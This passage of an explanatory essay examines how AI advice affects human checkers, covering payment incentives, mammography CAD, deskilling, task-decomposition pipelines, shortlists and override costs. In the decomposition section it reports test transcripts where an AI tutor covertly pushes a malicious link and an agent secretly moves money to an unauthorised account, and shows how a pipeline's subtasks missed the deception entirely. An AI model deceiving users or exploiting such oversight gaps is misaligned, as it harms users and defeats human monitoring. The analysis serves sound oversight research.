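The switch can be sudden. As long as the effort of doing a task lowers this second worker's payoff by less than 1.4 units, she does every task herself. Above that, she delegates every one. A small improvement in the AI, or a slightly more tiring job, could therefore make a careful worker stop checking altogether. These payoffs are illustrative, and real workers probably change more gradually, but an employer can't assume that checking won't decline next year because it hasn't declined this year.

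Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, are more optimistic about people with accurate beliefs about the AI. In their model, a stronger AI raises the joint output of such a worker and the AI. Their result differs because they measure total success across many projects. The worker has a fixed amount of effort to spread over these projects, so whatever she saves on one goes into another. If she overrates the AI, she puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a stronger AI lowers the total. Similarly, a rater who saves five minutes per sentence might label more sentences correctly per day but a smaller share of them. The share may matter more for training data, where wrong labels do harm.

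### The price of looking for rare errors

An employer who wants people to check the AI could pay them for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose that checking an answer takes effort that a worker values at 50 cents and catches every error, and that her employer pays a fixed sum for each correct answer. Checking changes her pay only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking is worthwhile only if the payment is at least $5, because just one check in ten earns her a payment she would otherwise have missed. The minimum rises to $50 if the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and to $500 at 0.1%. She would collect that payment on almost every answer, including all those the AI got right without her.

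According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm in this position may delay using the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It can also look for an AI whose failures are predictable, so that people know which cases to check.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay is linear in accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Neither spot checks nor comparing workers' answers with each other changes this. For more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for a perfect record, they prove a lower bound on the payment that grows more slowly but still without limit as p approaches zero.

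The proofs assume that pay can't fall below zero. If the employer could fine the worker $50 for every error she missed, she would check advice with a 1% error rate, at little cost to the employer. But a $50 fine for a mistake on a 50-cent check would be hard to impose.

Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors in the AI's answers on a small, random share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for catching them. With planted errors in 2% of tasks and a $25 bonus, checking earns a worker an average of 50 cents per task, however accurate the AI otherwise is. The scheme depends on workers being unable to tell planted errors from natural ones, because if they learn to do so, they will look only for the planted ones.

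These results assume that people check only for money. Many professionals also check because they feel responsible or fear blame, and a theorem can't show how much they would still check for those reasons when nearly every answer is right.

If a worker stops checking an AI that is more accurate than she is, she still does better on average than she would alone, and her employer loses only the extra accuracy her checks would have added. She may do worse than she would alone if the AI is less accurate than she is, as in the 98% and 99% example, or if a few errors matter far more than the rest. The second risk applies to someone overseeing an AI for rare dangerous outputs. She might have caught most of them alone, and a high average accuracy is little evidence that the AI will.

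### Where the marks are, and where they aren't

Advice also changes where people look. Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram that might be cancer. In the United States, its use with digital screening mammograms rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to the scoping review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Radiologists generally read the image themselves before they looked at the marks. A radiologist can search anywhere and dismiss any mark, but she may search an unmarked area less carefully if she expects the software to have marked any cancer there.

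In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) had 20 film readers judge 60 cases with the software's output and 19 others judge the same cases without it. The cases included an unusually large number of cancers on which the software had failed. Readers who saw the output found fewer of the cancers the software had left unmarked than readers who did not see it.

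Software marks can help people find more cancers when the mix of cancers is more ordinary. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without marks. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women whose cancer appeared after a screening mammogram had seemed normal, and the software marked the cancer in 16 of them. The radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of these mammograms with marks and 32.2% without. But they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer when they had marks, up from 16.9%, and all 19 recalled more women.

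Whether they did worse depends on how common cancer is and how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. If the same changes applied to 1,000 women, six of whom had cancer, the marks would lead to about 0.6 more cancers found and about 70 more healthy women recalled. These figures are only a rough guide because the cancers in the experiment were unusually hard to see, but they show that a gain in a test with many cancers can look much worse in a clinic where few women have cancer.

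Results from clinics were similar. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 US facilities, some of which adopted CAD during the study. At those facilities, the share of healthy women correctly given a normal result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no significant change in the number of cancers found. The facilities chose whether to adopt the software, so other differences between them may have contributed.

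Later experiments varied how the marks appeared. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), some participants saw the marks automatically and others had to ask for them.

| Marks | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shown automatically | 26% | 30% |
| Shown on request | 32% | 17% |

Letting people choose when to see the marks reduced false alarms but did not make them better at finding cancers. In both conditions, participants missed many cancers when the mark was in the wrong place or absent. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, suspected that marks drawn on the image capture attention and hide tissue, so they tested a written message beside the image instead. They found that changing the message affected how well people detected cancer.

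Modern AI has done better in practice. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard reading found 5.1, with false positives at 1.5% in both groups. In later results, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those the readers missed. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to test non-inferiority.

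MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can use AI to save a lot of time without doing worse, but it doesn't compare the same radiologist with and without advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that the AI was also used to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. A reader could therefore have missed more of the cancers the AI didn't mark, even though the programme as a whole missed fewer cancers. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) points out that MASAI is also the only randomised trial to have shown higher detection, and that it tested one AI system in one country.

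### When more effort might not help

An experiment with nurses suggests that laziness is not why people miss findings. The researchers, who describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate how worried they were about the patient. Participants reviewed cases without AI, with an AI's estimate of the patient's risk, with its annotations on the patient's vital signs, and with both.

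The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% means participants were more worried about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were. Participants found some of the cases with the most misleading predictions easy without AI.

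Follow-up analyses suggested that participants had neither stopped trying nor knowingly left the decision to the AI. They could not reliably tell when its predictions were wrong. The annotations, which only highlighted data, had a similar but weaker effect even without a prediction. If highlighting changes which facts a nurse thinks about, paying her to try harder may not make her think about the rest. The percentages come from the best and worst cases, so they don't show whether participants did better or worse over a normal mix of patients.

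### Recruiters with a better assistant

In the best-known experiment on how the quality of AI affects effort, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Some had an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75%, and some had none. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, which Dell'Acqua called falling asleep at the wheel. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that they also made worse decisions than recruiters with the weaker AI or no AI.

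The accuracy figures don't support that last comparison. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reconstructed them from the working paper.

| Recruiters had | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72.3% |
| The weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| The better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

On these figures, neither group with AI did worse than the group without it. The guarantee therefore held for raw accuracy, although people cite this experiment as a warning about AI assistance.

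The recruiters with the better AI scored more than ten points below the AI itself, so they must have rejected its correct advice on at least a tenth of the applications. Collins concludes that they didn't defer to the AI enough, since recruiters who accepted everything would have scored 85%. They could have been both inattentive and too quick to override the AI. Someone who barely reads an application but still overrides the AI now and then will often do so in the wrong cases.

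Collins also doubts that the one-point difference between the two AI groups is real. On Dell'Acqua's main measure, which took recruiters' confidence into account, the group with the weaker AI did better by a margin that only just reached statistical significance. One group had also read that its AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had read that its AI performed "well" and made "some". This wording might have affected recruiters more than the AI's accuracy did. Collins thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to replicate than the difference in recruiters' accuracy.

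In a model by the economist Susan Athey, a worse AI might still be the better choice when human effort is essential but badly rewarded. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* explains that an AI whose results people dislike can motivate them to pay attention, because they will be unhappy with the outcome if they don't. The benefit of that extra attention has to outweigh the loss from the AI's lower accuracy. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the weaker AI was ten points less accurate, but recruiters who used it did about one point better.

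### When the unaided baseline moves

Comparing people with and without AI treats their unaided ability as fixed. But that ability can rise with practice, as it did for the raters in the fact-checking study, and it can fall if people stop practising because the AI helps them.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4%.

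The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The patients before and after were also different people, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Even if AI caused all of it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing polyps marked on the screen might look less carefully when the marks are missing, and might recover quickly once she knew the marks weren't coming back.

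In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared how well people performed unaided after doing a task with or without AI advice. In their second study, 111 people played an endgame of the board game Othello with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the researchers had told the best move, while 100 people played it alone. Everyone then played two similar endgames without AI. The group with advice averaged more discs in the first endgame (27.3 of 64, compared with 21.5). In the later endgames, it averaged 0.25 more discs than the other group, with a confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more.

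That interval rules out a loss of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is evidence against a large immediate drop. But the participants were novices who had help with a single puzzle. Unlike a doctor who works with AI every day, they had little skill to lose and little time in which to lose it. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Bastani and others in which unrestricted access to a chatbot impaired people's later unaided work, while a version designed for teaching avoided much of the harm.

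How people used the help may matter. Players who often explained their own thinking to the AI did better in the later, unaided games. Those who often asked it for the move did worse in them, although they tended to score higher while the AI was available. These are correlations, and people who think aloud may be more engaged to begin with. Players who had received help also rated their own success in the unaided games higher than the other group did, even though the two groups' results were almost the same. People who overrate their unaided ability might stop using the AI when they still need it, or not notice if that ability declined.

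If unaided ability can fall, "the same person unaided" has two meanings. It can mean the person as she is today with the AI switched off, or as she would be if she had never used it. Suppose AI caused the entire drop in the Polish centres, and AI help then raised the doctors' detection rate from 22.4% to 26%. They would do better with AI than without it today, but worse than the 28.4% they achieved before it arrived. A doctor could still ignore the AI on any patient, but her detection rate would then be 22.4%.

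A trial that switches the AI off for randomly chosen cases measures how well doctors currently perform without it. That is the right comparison for a doctor deciding whether to use the AI on her next patient. A hospital deciding whether to introduce AI at all needs a trial that randomly assigns some doctors to work without it for months or years. METR had difficulty finding developers willing to do even half their tasks without AI, which suggests that such trials will become harder to run the longer researchers wait.

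## Tasks that the AI divides into parts

In nearly all the experiments so far, the person gave the final answer, so she could always give the one she would have given alone. In some systems, the person does not give the final answer. These systems divide a task into subtasks and combine the subtasks' answers into a final answer, a method called decomposition and recomposition. A typical pipeline has four stages.

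1. The AI chooses the subtasks.
2. It answers each one and gives its confidence in the answer.
3. It flags the answers it is unsure about. The person has to answer those subtasks herself, and she may correct the others too.
4. The AI combines all the answers into a final one.

She can override every answer on the list, but the AI writes the final answer. The argument for the no-worse guarantee requires that she can give the same final answer as she would alone. If she reads the whole task and concludes that the answer is B, she has to find subtask answers that will lead the AI to B, and there may not be any.

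Suppose a rater is checking the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed after the flood of 1950." The AI divides the check into two subtasks, finding out when the bridge opened and whether there was a flood in 1950. The rater knows that the bridge never closed, but neither subtask covers that. She confirms the date and the flood, and the AI rates the sentence as accurate. If she had checked the sentence alone, she would have marked it inaccurate.

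### How small errors add up

Even when the list of subtasks is complete, small errors in the parts can make the whole unreliable. Suppose a task has eight subtasks, the final answer is right only if all eight are, and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets 0.95⁸, or 66%, of whole tasks right. A person who ensures that two of the eight answers are right raises that to 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. Although she has made no mistakes, she still does worse than someone who gets 75% of whole tasks right alone. Ensuring that a third answer is right would put her ahead, at 77%.

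The errors may not be independent. If they all fall in the same few tasks, the pipeline could get as many as 95% of tasks right after her two corrections. If no two fall in the same task, the six subtasks that are still wrong each spoil a different task, and the pipeline gets 70% of tasks right.

Which answers the AI flags matters more. Suppose it is right 99% of the time on six of the subtasks but only 84% on the other two. Without her, it gets 66% of whole tasks right. If it flags the two weak subtasks and she makes sure both are right, the figure rises to 94%, but if it flags two of the strong ones, she adds only about one point.

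This calculation underestimates the chance of success if some subtasks don't matter, and overestimates it if the AI also makes mistakes when it combines the answers. If the AI combined them correctly only 95% of the time, the 73.5% would fall to about 70%, and she couldn't fix that by correcting the parts.

### A pipeline tested on many kinds of question

Xu and colleagues tested such a pipeline alongside the two-suggestion display described earlier. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, including fact searches, long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three online raters answered it without either form of help.

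On 952 test questions, excluding those from one source that was too easy for the AI, the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the AI's answer 68.9%. Routing raised accuracy only to 69.3%. The raters were right and the AI wrong on 85 questions, but routing sent only nine of these to people because the AI was confident about most of them.

Xu and colleagues tested two forms of assistance on the questions from each source on which the AI was least confident, and they report results for 122 of these questions. Some raters saw the AI's two most likely answers before giving their own. Others worked in a delegation pipeline, in which GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks, flagged those on which its confidence was below 80% (about two per question), and combined the answers.

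| Kind of question | Number | People alone | With two suggestions | With delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact searches | 20 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Long stories | 16 | 35.4% | 54.2% | 54.3% | 62.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 20.3% | 26.8% | 22.8% | 26.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 36.1% | 44.4% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
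| Detecting deception | 17 | 51.0% | 68.6% | 0% | 82.4% |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% | 37.7% |

The figures for people are averages over individual raters' answers. The deception row combines three sources and is calculated from their separate results.

Raters who saw two suggestions did better than unaided raters in every row. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, raters who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time, presumably because the AI's second choice was sometimes correct, and those who rejected the suggestions were right 29% of the time. Although raters could enter any answer, they tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

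Raters in the delegation pipeline could not ignore the AI's advice, and their overall accuracy was two percentage points below the unaided baseline. All of that loss came from the deception questions. On the other 105 questions, they scored about 31%, compared with about 25% for unaided raters.

### The gardening tutor

For each deception question, raters had to say whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one transcript, an AI tutor gave a user gardening advice while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this question into ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds, which groundcover plants to choose and how to keep cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a rater could have corrected every answer without affecting the verdict on the tutor.

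In another transcript, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and flagged none. When an assistant promoted a false claim, the subtasks did include checking the claim, but the two that went to the rater were about sources and other possible motives, not whether the assistant was being deceptive.

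A score of 0% is worse than guessing, since these were yes-or-no questions. Even answering "not suspicious" every time would normally score above 0%, because about a third of the transcripts in the three collections were innocent. The pipeline may therefore often have returned something that didn't answer the question, such as a summary of the gardening advice.

Better flags would not have fixed this, because a flag marks an answer in which the AI has low confidence, and the problem here was a missing question. The AI's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones across the three deception collections.

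### Where dividing the question helped

Delegation did best on fact searches that required several linked facts, such as finding a politician who joined a certain council in the same year as two other events. It split these questions into a separate search for each fact, and the AI flagged about half of the subtasks for the raters. Unaided people are good at single-fact searches. In the larger set of questions, they were right and the AI was wrong on 12 fact searches, all of which needed only one fact.

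The gain over the unaided baseline on long stories has a different explanation. The AI flagged only one in 200 of those subtasks, so raters were required to do almost nothing, and the gain came largely from the AI replacing them. The 54% is mostly the AI's own work, and it is below the 62.5% the AI scored when it answered the questions without dividing them.

On some of the science questions, the AI also answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence and flagged none, but this time its final answer was wrong. On some logic puzzles, it translated each character's statement into formal logic with complete confidence but left out the step of working out which statements could be true together. Xu and colleagues conclude that delegation helps when a task splits into independent problems and hurts when someone has to consider the whole task at once or when the task needs expertise that the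 raters lack.

### How much the results can support

The groups are very small, with seven, six and four questions from the three deception sources and 46 from the largest source in the table. Results on so few questions can depend on how researchers score them. On fact searches, the average individual answer improved with two suggestions, but the majority answer was right on 30% of questions, down from 45% for unaided raters.

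The overall difference between delegation and the unaided baseline may be noise. Even if all the raters' answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about nine points worse with delegation to four points better. Xu and colleagues also report that delegation did significantly better than people alone, but that result is for a hybrid that used the AI's answer to the whole question when the AI's confidence was high enough, so it doesn't show that people do better inside the pipeline.

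Raters in the unaided baseline could still use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The experiment therefore compares people with and without this particular pipeline, and some of the baseline work may have been done by other chatbots. The baseline also had 420 people, compared with 46 who received suggestions and 59 in the delegation condition.

The correct answer to every science question was the first option. Raters chose it 38% of the time, compared with 21% for the first option on other multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias, but it could also reflect knowledge of the right answers. If a habit of choosing the first option helped unaided raters, they lost that advantage when they delegated, because the AI chose the final option.

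Xu and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether raters in the pipeline saw the AI's answers. They describe an interface that shows the AI's answer next to each subtask, but in their analysis they say that raters worked without seeing these answers. They found no sign that delegation led raters to adopt the AI's mistakes, and they explain this by the raters not having seen its answers. That explanation fails if the raters did see them.

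The failure on deception is more convincing than the other results, although it rests on 17 questions. Unaided raters gave 26 right answers out of 51, while raters in the pipeline gave none, and the lists of subtasks show how the pipeline left out the original question.

### What decomposition was supposed to do

Early proposals in oversight research also divided tasks into parts, but they gave the person a larger role. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for training AI on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. A person breaks a question into a series of subquestions, copies of the AI answer them, and the person decides on the final answer. The AI then learns to imitate these final answers, which makes it a more useful assistant in the next round.

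In this scheme, the person controls the first and last stages, which the AI controls in Xu and colleagues' pipeline. For example, someone comparing two designs for a transit system might ask about their costs, usefulness and risks. Deciding how much each consideration matters is a value judgement, and Christiano and colleagues want the AI to learn such judgements from how the person combines the answers.

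The method also relies on something very close to the no-worse guarantee. Because the AI's answers are random at the start of training, Christiano and colleagues treat the person with her AI assistants as essentially equivalent to the person alone. This is true only if she can ignore useless answers, which participants in the experiments on useless advice did not fully manage to do. Christiano and colleagues expect that as the AI improves, it might also choose the subquestions. If it combined the answers too, the person would be in the same position as Xu and colleagues' raters.

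Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in the person's place. The AI learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on the correct answers. But, as they say, the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks into parts. Their essential assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the AI does better than one copy. Even if that is true, the person could do worse than she would alone on tasks where she is better than the AI.

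*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to a real task, summarising books. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries at each level, but they judged a summary only against the text the model had received, which above the lowest level was a set of summaries.

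Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 new books and rate the final summaries. On average, the summaries were significantly worse than human ones, though a few were as good. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any separate stage. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from one level to the next, as in the arithmetic with eight subtasks.

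Some of the errors could not be seen by checking only the step that produced them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Someone comparing that summary with the passage would have had little reason to object. Small signs of growing love or resentment can similarly get lost, because each one is too minor to include in its chapter's summary.

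This does not show that the people did worse than they would have without the AI. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting judgements of whole books without dividing the task would cost more than 50 times as much per judgement, mainly because someone has to read the book. A person with only a few minutes can hardly judge a summary of a novel alone, so using the AI can't make her judgement much worse. A pipeline that leaves out the question could do more harm to a rater who can read a transcript in ten minutes and judge it correctly half the time.

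### Keeping the final answer with the person

In a newer experiment, people followed the AI's division of a task but kept the final decision. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) had 233 people check claims that contained several facts. One claim was that a trade agreement was a treaty, that its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and that all World Trade Organization members had joined it. Some participants checked each fact separately, with supporting documents and the AI's intermediate answers, before judging the whole claim. Others judged the whole claim in one step with the AI's advice.

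Dividing the claim did not improve accuracy overall, though it helped when the AI's advice was misleading. He and colleagues also asked some participants to reflect on how useful each document was, hoping they would check the parts more carefully. Those participants did worse, probably because the extra step was too demanding. Both ways of working included AI advice, so the experiment can't show how people would have done alone. It does suggest that checking the parts can help people reject a bad overall answer when the decision is theirs.

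Another option is to let people change how the AI divides the task. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users edited an AI agent's step-by-step plan for tasks such as arranging a trip before the agent carried it out. A rater who could edit the list of questions about weeds and cats could add "Is the tutor behaving suspiciously?" But she would have to notice that the question was missing, and the AI could still combine the answers badly.

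To restore the guarantee, the system has to show the person the original task and let them answer it as a whole. Xu and colleagues' raters could see the original question beside the subtasks, but they also needed a place to answer it, and the system would have had to treat that answer as final. The subtasks would then be advice that an ideal decision-maker could ignore. Real raters might still follow them too readily, or spend so long on them that they had no time left for the original question.

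The option to answer a question whole could help a lot even if people used it rarely. If raters had answered the 17 deception questions whole, as accurately as the unaided raters did, and left the rest to the pipeline, their overall accuracy would have been about 33.5%, compared with 28.4% unaided. They could have made that choice just by noticing that the subtasks didn't address the question they had been given, without knowing how accurate the AI was.

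Xu and colleagues suggest having the AI recognise deception tasks and write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour. This would probably have helped with the gardening tutor, but it covers only omissions the designers have foreseen. They also suggest showing raters the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. That comes closer to restoring the guarantee because raters would judge the whole conversation, although they might read the unmarked passages less carefully.

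For texts too long to read in full, Wu and colleagues suggest letting people consult the original when the summaries they receive are confusing or contradictory. They didn't try this, partly because their models could take in only a limited amount of text. With that access, someone who doubted the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* could have read the surrounding pages and found the dance, without reading the rest of the novel.

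## How the person's choices are laid out

A system can leave the final answer to the person and still affect how well she does when she ignores its advice. For example, it may offer her only some of the possible answers, or make her justify any disagreement. It may also show its answer before she has formed her own, or send her only hard cases.

### Choosing from a shortlist

A doctor who has to choose among sixteen diagnoses may find the choice easier if software cuts the list to three. But if she has to pick from those three, she will be wrong whenever the software leaves out the right answer. Suppose the shortlist contains the right answer in 90% of cases, and she then picks it 93% of the time. She is right in 0.90 × 0.93, or 83.7%, of all cases. If she is right 85% of the time alone, the shortlist has made her worse, even though she chooses better from it than from the full list. To match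 her 85%, she would have to pick the right answer 94.4% of the time when it is on the shortlist.

The 1.3-point loss is the difference between two larger numbers. If the software's omissions are unrelated to her own mistakes, the list keeps her from giving a right answer she would have given alone in 8.5 of every hundred cases. In another 7.2, the shorter list leads her to a right answer she would have missed.

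In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) say that a system causes counterfactual harm when a person who would have succeeded alone fails with it. A system can cause such harm and still meet the no-worse guarantee if its gains are larger. For example, the software could harm a patient by removing the correct diagnosis from the doctor's options, even if it helps doctors make more correct diagnoses overall.

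In the systems studied, a classifier gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1. The shortlist contains the answer with the highest score and every other answer that scores at least 1 − λ, where the designer chooses λ. At λ = 0 the list has one answer, and at λ = 1 it has all of them, so the person chooses without the classifier's help.

Because the same person can't judge a case afresh both with the list and without it, Straitouri and colleagues assume that removing wrong answers never makes someone miss a right one she would otherwise have picked. Harm then occurs exactly when she would have been right alone and the list omits the right answer. A designer can estimate how often this happens from people's unaided answers, before anyone uses the system. No one can test this assumption. A weaker one, that removing wrong answers doesn't lower people's success rate on average, is testable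 but gives only a range for how often harm occurs. For the doctor above, the range would be 8.5 to 22 harmed cases per hundred, which is too wide to be much use.

To keep harm within a chosen limit, the designer takes n past cases that people answered without help. For each λ, she counts the cases in which the person was right but the list would have omitted the right answer. She then picks the smallest λ for which (count + 1)/(n + 1) is within the limit. With a limit of 1%, she needs at least 99 cases, even if none of them shows harm.

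Straitouri and colleagues tested this on blurred photographs that people had sorted into 16 categories. Every shortlist that left out any category caused some harm, meaning that it turned some right answers into wrong ones, and the lists that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm. So a designer has to choose between more right answers overall and less harm.

### An "Other" button, and lists that help

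The obvious fix is to add an "Other" option that lets people give an answer outside the list. An ideal decision-maker would do at least as well with it, since it only adds to her choices. But *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a study with 2,751 participants and the same kind of photographs, in which people did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could also pick "Other". Presumably they left the list too often when it contained the right answer. The comparison shows that the option needed for the guarantee can lower average performance. It doesn't show that either group did worse than unaided people, because both groups had the list.

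Forced shortlists can also raise performance well above the unaided baseline. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. An AI agent scored each possible move, and the system blocked the moves that scored too far below the best one. People using the system were not free to ignore the AI, yet they scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the agent. The agent itself scored about 27% higher than unaided players, so people would have gained nearly as much by following it on every move.

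Much of the research on shortlists uses conformal prediction sets, which are lists built to contain the right answer at a chosen average rate, such as 95%. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) collected 42,500 answers from 600 people and found that these lists made people more accurate than fixed-length lists or no help did. But they could lower accuracy on groups of cases where the model did particularly badly. For example, if a fifth of cases are unusual, lists that contain the right answer 90% of the time overall might contain it in 95% of ordinary cases but only 70% of unusual ones. Someone who must choose from these lists can't score above 70% on the unusual cases.

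*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reported less favourable results from another experiment with 600 people. On ordinary images, people did worse with conformal sets than with a fixed number of suggestions. They did better with conformal sets only on images unlike those the model had learned from. The researchers also noticed that people tended to rely too much on the predictions.

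How a list affects people depends on how they use it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) distinguishes several strategies, including choosing only from the list. Some people reach their own answer first and then check whether it is on the list. They can still give their unaided answer, provided the software accepts it.

### When the order of the list matters

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, ask when choosing from an algorithm's list improves the result. In their model, an algorithm ranks n options and shows the person its top k. She then picks the one she ranks highest among those k. Both rankings contain random errors, and rankings that put more pairs of options in the wrong order are less likely.

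The paper proves that the person and the AI find the best option more often together than either would alone if they are equally accurate, their errors are independent and the list has two options. The table applies the paper's model to three options, with the person and the AI each accurate enough to find the best one about two thirds of the time.

| Who chooses | Finds the best option |
|---|---|
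| Person alone, or algorithm alone | 66.5% |
| Person picks from the algorithm's top two, using her own ranking | 69.3% |
| Person picks from the algorithm's top two, but anchors fully on its order | 55.2% |

In the second row, the algorithm helps the person by removing an option that is usually bad. A somewhat worse algorithm would still keep her at or above her baseline, as long as it would find the best option on its own at least about 59% of the time.

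The last row describes someone who takes the algorithm's order as the truth, so her choices no longer reflect her own knowledge of the options but still include her own mistakes. Donahue and colleagues prove that such a person does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either of them is. She may still do as well as she would on her own, but in this example the algorithm would have to be right at least about 87% of the time.

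Full anchoring is an extreme case, and in their simulations weak anchoring to the algorithm's order did not always remove the benefit. But raters in Xu and colleagues' experiment tended to settle on the first of two suggestions even when the second was right, which suggests that anchoring does occur. A designer could weaken it by shuffling the list, but this would hide which answer the AI ranks as most likely.

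### The price of overriding

Software often fills in its recommendation as the default. Accepting it takes one click, while overriding it may mean writing a justification or asking a supervisor to approve. Suppose there are two possible answers and the person disagrees with the AI. Let q be the chance that her answer is right, L what an error costs her and k what it costs her to override. Her expected losses are

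accept: qL

override: (1 − q)L + k.

She overrides only if q is greater than 1/2 + k/(2L).

If an error costs her as much as 50 minutes of work and the justification takes ten minutes, she has to be more than 60% sure. Once the justification costs as much as an error, she never overrides, however sure she is. (With more than two possible answers, she overrides if her answer is more likely to be right than the AI's by more than k/L.)

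Filling in the AI's answer and requiring a justification to override it can make a person with accurate beliefs do worse than she would alone. Suppose she has a 55% chance of being right in a certain set of disagreements with the AI. Alone, she would give her own answer and be right in 55 of a hundred. With the AI's answer filled in, she accepts it and is right in 45. She loses one right answer in every ten such cases on average, and the AI has to make up for that by correcting her in other cases. In this model, the justification form only raises the confidence she needs to override, even if the people who added it wanted her to think harder about overriding.

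Fear of blame works similarly. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a person who suffers more from an error when she has departed from a recommendation and, in another version, suffers from any departure, whether or not it leads to an error. Liability could have the first effect, since a doctor who made an error after ignoring the software may have more to explain to a court than one who made an error by following it.

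Suppose that overriding carries no penalty in itself, but an error after an override adds b to her loss. She then overrides only if q is greater than (L + b)/(2L + b). If blame doubles the loss from an error, so that b equals L, she needs to be more than two thirds sure to override.

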